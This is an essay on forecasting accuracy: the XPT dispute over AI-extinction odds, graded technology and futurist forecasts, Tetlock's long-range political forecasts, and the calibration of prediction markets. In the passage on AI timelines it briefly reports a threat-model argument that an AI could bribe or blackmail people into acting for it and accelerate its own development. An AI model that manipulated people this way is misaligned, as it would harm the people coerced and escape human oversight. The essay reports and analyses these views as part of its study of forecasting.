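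The same arithmetic applies to the sceptics. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't also see more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate above 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute says in its summary that if a single question could settle most of the dispute, the two sides would already disagree less. Better cruxes may exist, and several surprises together could have a larger effect, but the researchers didn't ask about combinations.

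The groups also cared about different questions. Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, each group would learn most from whether people like themselves had changed their minds. If at least three of five named AI alignment researchers halved their odds of catastrophe, the median concerned participant would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic wouldn't move. If the median superforecaster from the XPT raised their odds of AI extinction to at least 5%, the median sceptic would rise to 1%. A sceptic might reasonably assume that something important must have happened if careful sceptics had changed their minds by 2030.

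Some popular topics did not matter to the median participant in either group, including whether US economic growth would average 4% a year to 2030 and whether the government would require tests before companies deployed AI. Explosive growth mattered more to the concerned group, but participants disagreed about what it would mean. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year before 2070, ten of the 22 would become more worried, eight less worried, and four neither. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show that very powerful AI had arrived.

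### Have the sceptics heard the arguments?

After the XPT, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the case for AI risk before and couldn't absorb it in a few months alongside a dozen other topics. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), gives this some support. Many of its respondents knew little about basic ideas in AI safety, and those who knew least were also the least worried. But their lack of worry could also explain their lack of knowledge, because people who aren't worried have little reason to read about AI safety.

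The follow-up is a better test because the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. By the end, each group could describe the other's best arguments much as the other group did, but the sceptics' median estimate had risen by just 0.02 percentage points.

Ignorance is therefore unlikely to explain these 11 people's views. The evidence is weaker for superforecasters in general, because the researchers chose sceptics who had stayed below 1% in the XPT. This excluded anyone the arguments had already persuaded in 2022.

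### Do they expect different AI?

The groups agree that powerful AI, defined as AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, will probably arrive by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. They disagree about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450, with three sceptics answering "never".

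Sceptics attributed the delay to the remaining 5% of fields, which might include many important tasks, and to robots, which they expected to improve more slowly than software. They added that companies and governments might decide not to use the most powerful systems, or find them too expensive. Concerned participants replied that an AI wouldn't need robots if it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it, and that AI able to do research would soon speed up its own development.

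The two groups' estimates are closer when the deadline is longer. The researchers asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, in which AI causes extinction, halves the population, or makes people so miserable that they rate their lives below 4 out of 10 on average.

| When a bad outcome from AI occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
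| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

These are medians, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%. Over a thousand years the two sides are only ten percentage points apart, so part of their disagreement about 2100 is about timing. But the broader definition is also part of the reason the gap is so small. When the researchers kept the 2100 deadline and asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%.

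A survey after the XPT also tried to separate the arrival of AI from its dangers by asking participants for the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that superforecasters said 1%, up from the 0.225% that the same people had given for extinction caused by AI, and that AI experts said 6%, up from 2%. The increase may come mostly from the wording, because the medians for extinction from any cause in the main tournament were already 1% and 6%.

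### Where each side starts

The sceptics start from the base rate. Humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, the world usually changes slowly, and many predictions of technological disaster have failed. They also argue that extinction would take a long chain of events. Someone would have to build a superintelligence, its goals would have to be incompatible with human life, people would have to fail to stop it, and it would have to reach even the most remote survivors. Blake pointed out that people dislike cockroaches but have never tried to hunt them all down.

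Concerned participants start from a different base rate. They point out that many large mammals died out when humans reached new continents, usually without humans intending to exterminate them. An AI could likewise kill people as a side effect of using the Earth's resources for something else. They think survival, rather than extinction, requires a long chain of events, because developers have to solve a hard technical problem while competition pushes them to hurry.

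Either way of counting can look reasonable. In a hypothetical case where disaster requires five events, each with a 30% chance given the ones before, its probability is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If survival instead requires three successes, each with a 90% chance, the probability of disaster is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The difference between these results is close to the gap between the two groups, though none of the steps looks extreme. Forecasters could test their own estimates by calculating them both ways and finding out why the answers differ.

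Each side also objected to how the other reasoned. Blake complained that the concerned group spent "too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity" and built scenarios on theories with little connection to reality. Other sceptics said nobody had demonstrated the dangerous behaviour those theories predict. Concerned participants answered that past frequencies are a poor guide to a technology that would change the pace of change, and that very confident forecasts are unjustified when different base rates lead to such different estimates.

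These starting points explain more of the gap than ignorance does, and they fit the finding that people's odds were consistently high or low across all the dangers. But they don't explain why some people trust theoretical arguments and others trust base rates. Rosenberg and colleagues don't know why, but mention training, personality and social incentives as possible reasons. They noticed that sceptics were better at meeting deadlines and answering emails, but they didn't measure anyone's personality.

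The dispute affects priorities less than one might expect from the gap between the two groups' estimates. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." When the XPT's organisers asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent existential disasters, both gave AI the largest share.

### Who becomes an expert on extinction?

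People who think AI is harmless rarely make a career of studying how it might cause human extinction. The organisers also advertised the XPT where people worried about such risks gather, posting *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Many members of the effective altruism movement work on existential risk, and about 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that the experts who didn't drop out were unusually open to strange ideas, since few busy academics would choose to spend months debating human extinction with strangers.

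Selection would explain why experts gave higher odds than superforecasters for nuclear weapons and pandemics as well as for AI, but it probably doesn't explain everything. AI Impacts chose researchers for its 2023 survey because they had published at conferences, regardless of whether they worried about extinction. They answered a broader question, but their median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome is closer to the XPT experts' 3% than to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

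Superforecasters are also a selected group. They earned the title on short-range questions, where predicting that nothing dramatic will happen is often correct. This habit may make their forecasts less accurate over 78 years, or it may be a habit the experts need.

The early results don't favour either group. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy* reports that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk.

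## How accurate were technology forecasts made decades ahead?

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but people made hundreds of forecasts for the year 2000 in the 1960s and 1970s, and researchers have since graded them. One group found that 14% of long-range technology forecasts were right, while another gave the forecasts it graded an average score of 0.76 out of 1. The two sets of forecasts differed in quality, and the graders also defined "right" differently.

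### Five sets of grades

In 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published forecasts it had collected with the Delphi technique, which surveys experts over several rounds. Three years later the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. The researcher Richard Albright had eight experts grade that list (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*).

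In 2013 Fye and colleagues reported on about 300 technology forecasts they had graded for the US Defense Department. Carie Mullins, a member of that team, later graded the forecasts in RAND's study and 15 other documents for Open Philanthropy, and published the results in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). Kott and Perconti graded forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020 in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018).

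| Forecasts | Grader | Number | Horizon | Rule for a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Delphi study, 1964 | Mullins | 61 | Up to 36 years | Date right to within 30% of the horizon | 16–18% |
| Kahn and Wiener's innovations, 1967 | Albright | 100 | 33 years | Good average rating from eight judges | About 45% |
| Technology forecasts | Fye and colleagues | About 300, with the row below | 1–10 years | Date right to within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
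| Technology forecasts | Fye and colleagues | See above | Over 10 years | Date right to within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| All 16 documents, including RAND's | Mullins | 435 | 10–36 years | Date right to within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
| Military technology for 2020 | Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–29 years | Technology exists, with partial credit | Average 0.76 |

Under the 30% rule, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 counted as right if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. A forecast made in 1967 for 2000 had about ten years of leeway on each side. The rule is more lenient for longer horizons, which may be why Mullins found no decline in accuracy. The share of forecasts that were right was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years, and 36% beyond 20 years.

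Fye and colleagues used the same rule and found that accuracy fell steeply at long range. The choice of documents might explain the difference, because Open Philanthropy had picked reports for Mullins whose authors seemed to know their subject and to have worked hard on their forecasts. The subject doesn't explain it, since 37% of Mullins's technology forecasts were right, compared with 14% of Fye and colleagues' long-range ones.

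Mullins estimated that someone guessing dates at random would be right 21% of the time. After she removed a few outliers, the forecasts based on expert opinion were right 17% of the time. She wrote in her summary that every method beat guessing, but her test had only failed to show that the experts did worse than guessing, which is a much weaker result. Forecasts that extended a measured trend did best, at 48%. However, nearly all the expert forecasts came from RAND's study and the trend forecasts came from three other documents, so the experts may have done worse because RAND asked harder questions.

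Albright's judges rated each of Kahn and Wiener's innovations from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and he counted an average of 2 or lower as a success. The most successful forecasts included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. Human hibernation lasting months or years and nuclear explosives for mining were among the least successful. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than about half of those in other fields. Albright suggested that the costs of computing and communication were already falling steadily in 1967, so forecasters could extend an existing trend.

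Kott and Perconti found a similar pattern in military technology. Forecasts about sensors, communications and cyber warfare scored an average of 0.87 for accuracy, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. If the pattern holds, it is a reason to doubt forecasts of space elevators and Dyson swarms, which need materials and factories as well as information.

Lenient grading explains much of the high overall average of 0.76. A technology counted as available, even if it wasn't common, if any developed country had tested and qualified a working system, a company offered it for sale, or someone was using it experimentally. The judges could also give partial credit, so a tilt-rotor combat aircraft received about half a point. Kott and Perconti made the test harder in one respect, by deleting qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made". They completed the grading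 by 2018, two years before the forecasts were due, and used senior scientists employed by the US Army as judges. Both men held senior posts at the Army's research laboratory, which had an interest in showing that long-range forecasts can guide research spending.

Armies also fund the technologies they expect to need, so some of these forecasts may have helped bring about what they described, whereas human hibernation had no comparable funding.

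### Ray Kurzweil's four grades

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were accurate. According to his business partner Peter Diamandis, 115 of 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu graded Kurzweil's predictions from a Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited to support the claim. Luu counted 4 of 59 as right, or 7%.

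The two lists differ, so they don't isolate the effect of grading. Volunteers, many of them from LessWrong, provided a better comparison by grading 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. They rated each prediction from 1 (true) to 5 (false), and 12% of all their ratings were "true". But when Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction, only three of the 105 averages rounded to "true".

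| Grader | Predictions | What counts as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 | Correct, or off by a year or two | 86% |
| Volunteers, all ratings pooled | 105 | A rating of "true" | 12% |
| Luu | 59 | Correct as written | 7% |
| Volunteers, average for each prediction | 105 | An average that rounds to "true" | 3% |

The volunteers could skip predictions, so pooling their ratings gives extra weight to the predictions that most of them chose to grade. Averaging, by contrast, is very strict. If 40% of the volunteers rate a prediction "true" and the other 60% rate it "weakly true", its average is 1.6, so it fails.

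Luu also grades dates strictly. Kurzweil expected voice-activated typewriters by 1985 and telephones that translate conversations by the early 2000s. Both kinds of technology eventually arrived, so predicting them by 2100 would have been correct. An error of 20 years may not matter when the deadline is that distant.

An error in timing matters more when the forecaster keeps moving the date. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, so that people's remaining life expectancy would no longer fall as they aged. By 2016 he expected this in 2029. His forecast started from the claim that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year per year, but the actual rise was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. He then assumed that the rise would accelerate.

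Luu also found that the predictions Kurzweil got right tended to be his least adventurous, such as continued economic growth without a collapse and widespread use of cochlear implants, a kind of electronic hearing aid, in 2019. Those successes give little reason to trust his bolder predictions.

### Hit rates without probabilities

A hit rate doesn't tell us whether a forecaster was overconfident. If Kahn and Wiener had given each of their innovations a 45% chance, Albright's grades would make them almost perfectly calibrated. If they had given each a 90% chance, their average Brier score would be

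0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

which is much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

Kahn and Wiener seem to have put the probability of the innovations on their main list closer to 90%. Muehlhauser points out that they wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the opinions that these innovations were very likely. They also published a list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five in the odds, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. The innovations on the main list should therefore have been above 83%. This is an interpretation, because elsewhere in the book they deny trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

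Most long-range forecasts can't be reconstructed even this far. In his review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser names the lack of probabilities as one of several reasons he learned so little from old forecasts. Another is vague wording. RAND's experts expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. That could have come true in any of several decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. The experts also expected the military to have a light, rocket-type weapon for individual soldiers by 1984, but American soldiers had already carried bazookas in the Second World War. Mullins's team concluded that it had probably misunderstood the forecast.

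Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. A 1980 forecast was for 400 cities with more than a million people in 2000, but the available sources had no figure for exactly that year, and people disagree about where a city ends. Other forecasts gave figures for Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union, which no longer existed when the date arrived. Forecasters writing about 2100 can expect more of these problems, because countries, statistical agencies and definitions may disappear over the next 74 years.

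Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study but doesn't think anyone should draw major conclusions from it. The study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1975, for example, NASA forecast which antennas its deep-space stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so Mullins recorded an error of 13 years. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, but the forecast didn't count as a success because employment had passed 55% too early, in 1985. The rule could also be too lenient, as when it led to no error being recorded for a forecast that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000.

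Most studies also don't compare the forecasters with a simple method. In 1981, for instance, researchers described 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen by 2011 and nine would not. They were right about 13, or 72%, which sounds close to Kott and Perconti's 0.76. Tossing a coin for each development would have got about nine right, and someone who knew the field well might have found most of the 18 obvious.

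These studies also measure accuracy only for developments that forecasters thought of. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they didn't count technologies that appeared but nobody had forecast. Similarly, every probability on a list of odds for 2100 could be well calibrated even if the list omits the century's most important invention.

### Karnofsky's case for the futurists

Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes and was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, thinks the record is better than its reputation. For *The track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky 2022), he commissioned Arb Research to grade the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction. They were famous for entertaining stories, so he wasn't selecting people whose predictions had come true.

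Arb searched about a third of the nonfiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, and Karnofsky looked at the predictions for 30 or more years ahead. Asimov got about half of his right, and many of them were detailed and far from obvious. Clarke was right about as often, but his predictions were less impressive. Heinlein got closer to 35% right, and some of his correct predictions were very safe, such as that nobody would invent time travel. He also wrote in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered the cold.

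Karnofsky calls the three writers' combined record "mediocre" but not hopeless. He argues that if they could do this well with little effort, people should take today's forecasts about advanced AI more seriously, because the people making them spend thousands of hours on the work, weigh counterarguments and state probabilities.

Luu objects that Karnofsky's hit rates leave out ambiguous predictions, and also near misses, which should count as misses. Arb also gave full marks to passages that Luu wouldn't call predictions, including a series of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport. Stricter grading would lower the writers' scores substantially, though Luu concedes that they would still do much better than the professional futurists.

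Luu argues that the extra work can hide a guess inside a long calculation. One model that Karnofsky relied on gives a chance of transformative AI between 34% and 88%, depending on how much cheaper computing becomes after 2025. Luu thinks nobody with deep knowledge of computer chips had estimated that improvement. Stating the result as a probability then makes it look more certain than it is. AI has since advanced faster than almost everyone expected, which favours Karnofsky's conclusion but doesn't show that the model's assumptions were well founded.

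The objection about effort seems the stronger of the two. Karnofsky has shown that people can sometimes get non-obvious things right decades ahead, but not that more hours or more elaborate models make forecasts more accurate. None of the graded collections tests this.

Luu's explanation of what makes predictors accurate is also uncertain. Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, none of whom did well. The physicist Michio Kaku was right 3% of the time and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. For contrast, Luu added people remembered as good predictors, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his nine predictions right. Luu concludes that good predictors know their subject deeply and study their own mistakes, but admits that choosing people for their successes can make lucky people look skilful.

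Another of Luu's additions, the economist Bryan Caplan, had won all 23 of his settled bets. He mostly bet against claims he thought were wild, which is a good way to win but not a way to identify big changes in advance. He had also been lucky, as in 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left on 31 January 2020.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when AI would match humans. Experts and non-experts alike most often put it 15 to 25 years away. The experts also contradicted each other, and their predictions looked much like earlier ones that had already failed. This suggests that many people chose a date close enough to be interesting but too far away for them to be proved wrong soon. Forecasts made in 2026 no longer fit this pattern, since many give dates within five years.

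### Political forecasts over 25 years

The closest thing to a properly scored test of forecasts made decades ahead comes from politics. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and other well-informed people for probabilities of political outcomes over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, after the last period ended in 2022.

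Both groups, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, forecast which countries would openly declare that they had nuclear weapons, after at least one test explosion. The 1997 group also forecast which borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The researchers chose things that change slowly to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. The table shows average Brier scores over all three horizons, along with the score for using the overall base rate as the probability for every question.

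| Subject | Experts | Other forecasters | Base rate for every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | About 0.077 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.128 |

Everyone did better than the base rate, even though nobody could have known that rate in advance. On nuclear weapons, the experts clearly did better than the others, mainly because they were better at telling likely countries from unlikely ones. They also exaggerated the danger less, although Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that specialists would overrate the importance of their own subject. On borders, expertise made no significant difference, and scores worsened about two and a half times as fast as the horizon grew.

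These results are encouraging, but the experts' advantage depends heavily on a few events, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers among the countries on the list. When the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also built a bomb, the experts' lead grew. When they rescored them as if a nuclear war had occurred, it disappeared. The forecasters also worked quickly and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. That scale can't distinguish a 1% risk from a 4% risk, and much of the dispute about human extinction is over risks in that range.

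Tetlock's earlier work has a reputation for showing that experts can't predict more than a few years ahead. He once wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser checked the figures for Open Philanthropy and found a smaller decline than he had assumed. Experts' forecasts for one or two years ahead accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes, and those for mostly three to five years ahead accounted for about 13%, so the experts weren't very accurate over either period.

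Borders and nuclear arsenals are much easier to forecast than most of the events on lists for 2100. A forecaster in 1997 could look up which countries had weapons programmes, and most countries would stay as they were. Forecasters have no similar list to consult for an AI utopia. But Tetlock also asked the 1997 group for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 100 years, a deadline close to 2100. If the answers survive until 2097, they could be among the first century-long probabilities to be scored.

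### Grading by machine

Arb needed about eight weeks to find and grade the predictions of three writers. AI can do similar work quickly and cheaply. Karpathy (2025), *HN Time Capsule*, used ChatGPT 5.1 to grade a month of ten-year-old discussions on Hacker News, a website popular with programmers, for about $60.

HN Predictions' *The Ledger* covers the same website on a much larger scale. By 29 November 2026 it had extracted 14,035 predictions made since 2008 and graded 5,807 of them. It counts 41% of the graded predictions as cleanly true. Including those it calls partially true would raise the figure to about 53%, so the result depends on partial credit as much as in the older studies. Most of the graded predictions looked only a few years ahead, and some much less. For example, *The Ledger* credits one user with predicting on 12 November that Anthropic would go public that month, which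 it did a week later.

Easy predictions can improve a forecaster's reputation, as the ranking in another archive shows. *The Prediction Archive* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a database that uses AI to grade tens of thousands of predictions by public figures. The economist Alex Tabarrok was surprised to find himself ranked first in the world. The ranking uses the Wilson score, which allows for the uncertainty of a short record. In a common version, 23 successes out of 23 score 86%, and 900 out of 1,000 score 88%. This prevents someone from ranking first with a few lucky guesses, but the score ignores difficulty, so a person could climb the ranking by making hundreds of safe predictions. Tabarrok also warns that some statements the AI treats as predictions seem to be about current events.

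There is little published evidence on how closely machine grades match human ones. In a small test for *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had AI models read one article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14 predictions. In a typical run, the models found ten of them and gave seven the same score as Arb. Spicer had already adjusted the instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so a new article might have produced less agreement. When Spicer used the model o3-mini to grade 35 predictions about AI for *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far*, the results were substantially worse than the human grades. Both tests used old models, and current ones may well do better.

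Grading predictions before their deadline inflates the hit rate, and better models won't fix this. HN Predictions has graded 169 predictions with a target year of 2029 and counts 162 as true. The other 3,876 are pending. A prediction that something will happen by 2029 can come true at any time before the deadline, but it usually can't fail until the deadline passes. An archive of predictions for 2100 would have the same problem for 74 years, and its hit rate would look excellent for most of that time.

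## How well calibrated are forecasting platforms, markets and AI forecasters?

Researchers can check forecasts about the next few months within a year, so they can measure calibration directly instead of reconstructing it from old books. They now have results for more than a million questions. None ran for longer than about ten years, and most were much shorter.

### The Good Judgment Project

The competition that produced the first superforecasters began in September 2011. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, posed about 100 to 150 questions a year on world politics, according to Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, a team that recruited talented amateurs instead of specialists. It beat both the other academic teams and intelligence specialists with access to classified information, according to Advisor Perspectives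 (2026).

The project's researchers also assigned volunteers at random to different ways of working, so they could measure how each affected accuracy. In their book *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that a tutorial of about an hour on base rates and common biases improved accuracy by roughly 10% over the following year. Teams whose members could discuss the questions were on average 23% more accurate than people working alone.

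Some volunteers traded in prediction markets, while others answered polls, stating probabilities they could update as often as they liked. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a review by researchers from the project, concludes that the best polls, aggregated with the best methods, were often at least as accurate as the markets. *Crowd Prediction Systems*, by Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, found that who took part mattered more than which system they used, since small groups of elite forecasters beat larger crowds in both markets and polls.

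The project's statisticians gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. They also corrected for a weakness of averages. Suppose five people each say 70%, and each knows something the others don't. Someone who knew all five things would usually be more confident than 70%, but the average stays at 70%. The statisticians therefore moved the average away from 50%, which they call *extremising*. A common formula is

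*p*\* = *p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

where *p* is the average and *a* is greater than 1. If *a* is 2, a forecast of 70% becomes about 84%, and one of 9% becomes about 1%. To choose *a*, the statisticians needed earlier forecasts whose outcomes they knew.

The volunteers got plenty of feedback because the questions resolved quickly. They could also update their forecasts until a question closed, so many of the forecasts behind the superforecasters' reputation were made only weeks or days ahead.

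### A million resolved questions

In October 2026 Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University, Justin Dickerson and colleagues published a much larger test in PNAS. They collected 1,014,122 forecasts, covering ten years and twelve subjects, from Metaculus, Manifold and two real-money exchanges, Polymarket and Kalshi. Events given a probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time, according to the paper's abstract, quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026).

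An earlier version of the paper, *The knowability of the future*, adds that calibration emerges early, while information is still scarce. Calibration was already visible after the first quarter of a contract's life, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). Forecasts became more accurate as the event approached, mainly because people got better at telling which events would happen.

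Both kinds of improvement lower the Brier score, and a standard formula separates them. If a forecaster gives the same probability *f*ₖ to *n*ₖ events, a share *o*ₖ of those events happens, and the base rate across all *N* events is *ō*, then

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*)

The terms measure, in order, miscalibration, discrimination and the uncertainty of the questions. Ana, who gave all 100 events 30%, scores 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. Ben, who separated likelier events from less likely ones, scores 0 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.15. Cleo, who was overconfident, scores 0.036 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.186.

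The economics blogger Nicholas Decker was annoyed by the attention the PNAS paper received, because its headline result concerns only the miscalibration term. His *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (2026) compares the markets' Brier scores with those of other forecasts. The markets did well against all of them except sports betting odds, which are themselves market prices. On geopolitics, they also beat ViEWS, Uppsala University's model of combat deaths. The prices are therefore informative as well as calibrated.

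Gilead's team found that the platforms consistently overestimated the probability of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated it for events connected with elections. Conflict and technology account for most of the events on lists for 2100. If the same bias applied to those events, the published odds would be too high, although forecasters have underestimated AI progress.

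Other researchers have found weaker results for prediction markets. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University examined about 2,500 markets with $2.5 billion in bets. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* reports that Polymarket was the least accurate exchange in their study, followed by Kalshi, and that they suspected traders of following the herd. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) report that markets did worse than simple baselines on infectious disease, in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*.

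A Polymarket market on hantavirus shows how traders can react to alarming news. After an outbreak on a cruise ship in May 2026, they put the chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year at 19%. By the time Scientific American published an article about such markets in June, the price had fallen to 5%. A list of risks that used the first figure would have shown almost four times the market's later estimate.

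### Calibration by subject and time

A pooled result can hide errors that differ between subjects. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, looked for them in 292 million trades on about 327,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts. For each subject and each length of time before a contract closed, he estimated a slope *b* from the equation

log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log-odds implied by the price

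Log-odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so they are zero at 50%. If *a* is zero and the slope *b* is 1, the price equals the true probability. A slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. The table gives some of the slopes for Kalshi.

| Subject | Last hour | 24–48 hours before | One week to one month before | More than one month before |
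|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

With a slope of 1.83, a political contract trading at 70 cents corresponds to a true probability of about 83%. Le suggests that committed supporters of opposing sides bet against each other and keep the price too close to 50 cents. In the last hour of weather markets, prices are instead too far from 50 cents, perhaps because traders overreact to the latest forecast. These explanations are guesses, since the data don't identify the traders.

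Averaged over all subjects and trade sizes, the slope rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead. Entertainment is an exception in the pooled figures, at 0.96, although Le describes the tendency as common to every subject.

The error he finds in political prices is different from the PNAS paper's underestimation of elections. Suppose events priced at 30% happen 20% of the time, and an equal number priced at 70% happen 80% of the time. These prices are too close to 50%, but on average they neither overestimate nor underestimate. The pooled PNAS result can also be right even though political prices are badly calibrated, because errors in different subjects partly cancel and some subjects are much more common than others. Sports made up two-thirds of the Kalshi trades in Le's data. Asterisk (2026) puts sports at about 90% of Kalshi's betting volume, and sports, cryptocurrency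 and elections together at over 80% of Polymarket's.

Most of this betting is very short-range. Half of the single-contract trades on sports took place in the last 2.3 hours before the market closed. Large cryptocurrency trades had the longest median time to close of any group, at about eight months. Le's longest category is "more than one month", which combines contracts that have five weeks left with contracts that have three years left. Polymarket opened in 2020 and Kalshi in 2021, and Le's data end in December 2025, so no resolved contract in the data can have run for much more than five years.

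The PNAS data go back ten years, to the early days of Metaculus, but include only resolved questions. That leaves out a question Metaculus opened in 2018 about a space elevator by 2100.

### Why unlikely events look likelier than they are

When prices are too close to 50%, likely outcomes are too cheap and unlikely ones too expensive. Economists call this the *favourite–longshot bias*, after horse racing, where a longshot is a horse that few people expect to win. Researchers noticed in the 1940s that people who bet on longshots got back less of their money, on average, than people who bet on favourites. Economists still argue about whether bettors misjudge small probabilities or just enjoy the chance of a large win.

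The bias also appears on Metaculus, where users don't bet money. *Is The Wisdom of Crowds Prone to Exaggeration?* compares the site's forecasts with outcomes and finds that users overestimated the chances of near-impossible events and underestimated those of near-certain ones. A love of gambling can't explain that, so the bias probably comes partly from misjudging small probabilities.

The way exchanges work can also make prices overstate small probabilities. The lowest price on Kalshi is one cent, so a contract's price can't represent a probability of 0.3%. A trader who thinks a five-cent contract is worthless has to lock up 95 cents to earn five, which is a poor investment if the money stays locked up for decades.

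Relative to their size, the bias affects small probabilities much more than large ones. The table applies Le's correction, which uses the same formula as extremising, to three Metaculus forecasts. The slopes are his average for contracts with more than a month to run and his figure for politics over the same period.

| Event | Forecast | With a slope of 1.32 | With a slope of 1.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
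| Sustainable human presence off Earth by 2100 | 40% | 37% | 33% |
| Space elevator by 2100 | 9% | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| Dyson swarm under construction five years after AGI | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.004% |

The forecast for a presence off Earth hardly changes, while the one for a Dyson swarm falls by a factor of 6 or 70. The calculation illustrates how much an error of familiar size could matter, but it doesn't justify adopting the new numbers. Le left out trades below five cents and above 95 cents, so his slopes can't be assumed to hold for events at 0.3%. He also estimated them from market prices over months rather than Metaculus forecasts over decades.

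Overestimating small probabilities could matter even more for a list of technologies than for a single one. A reader who sees twenty unlikely technologies at 5% each will expect about one of them to exist by 2100. If the true probability of each is 1%, the expected number is 0.2, and the chance that none will exist is about 82%.

### How an AI forecaster works

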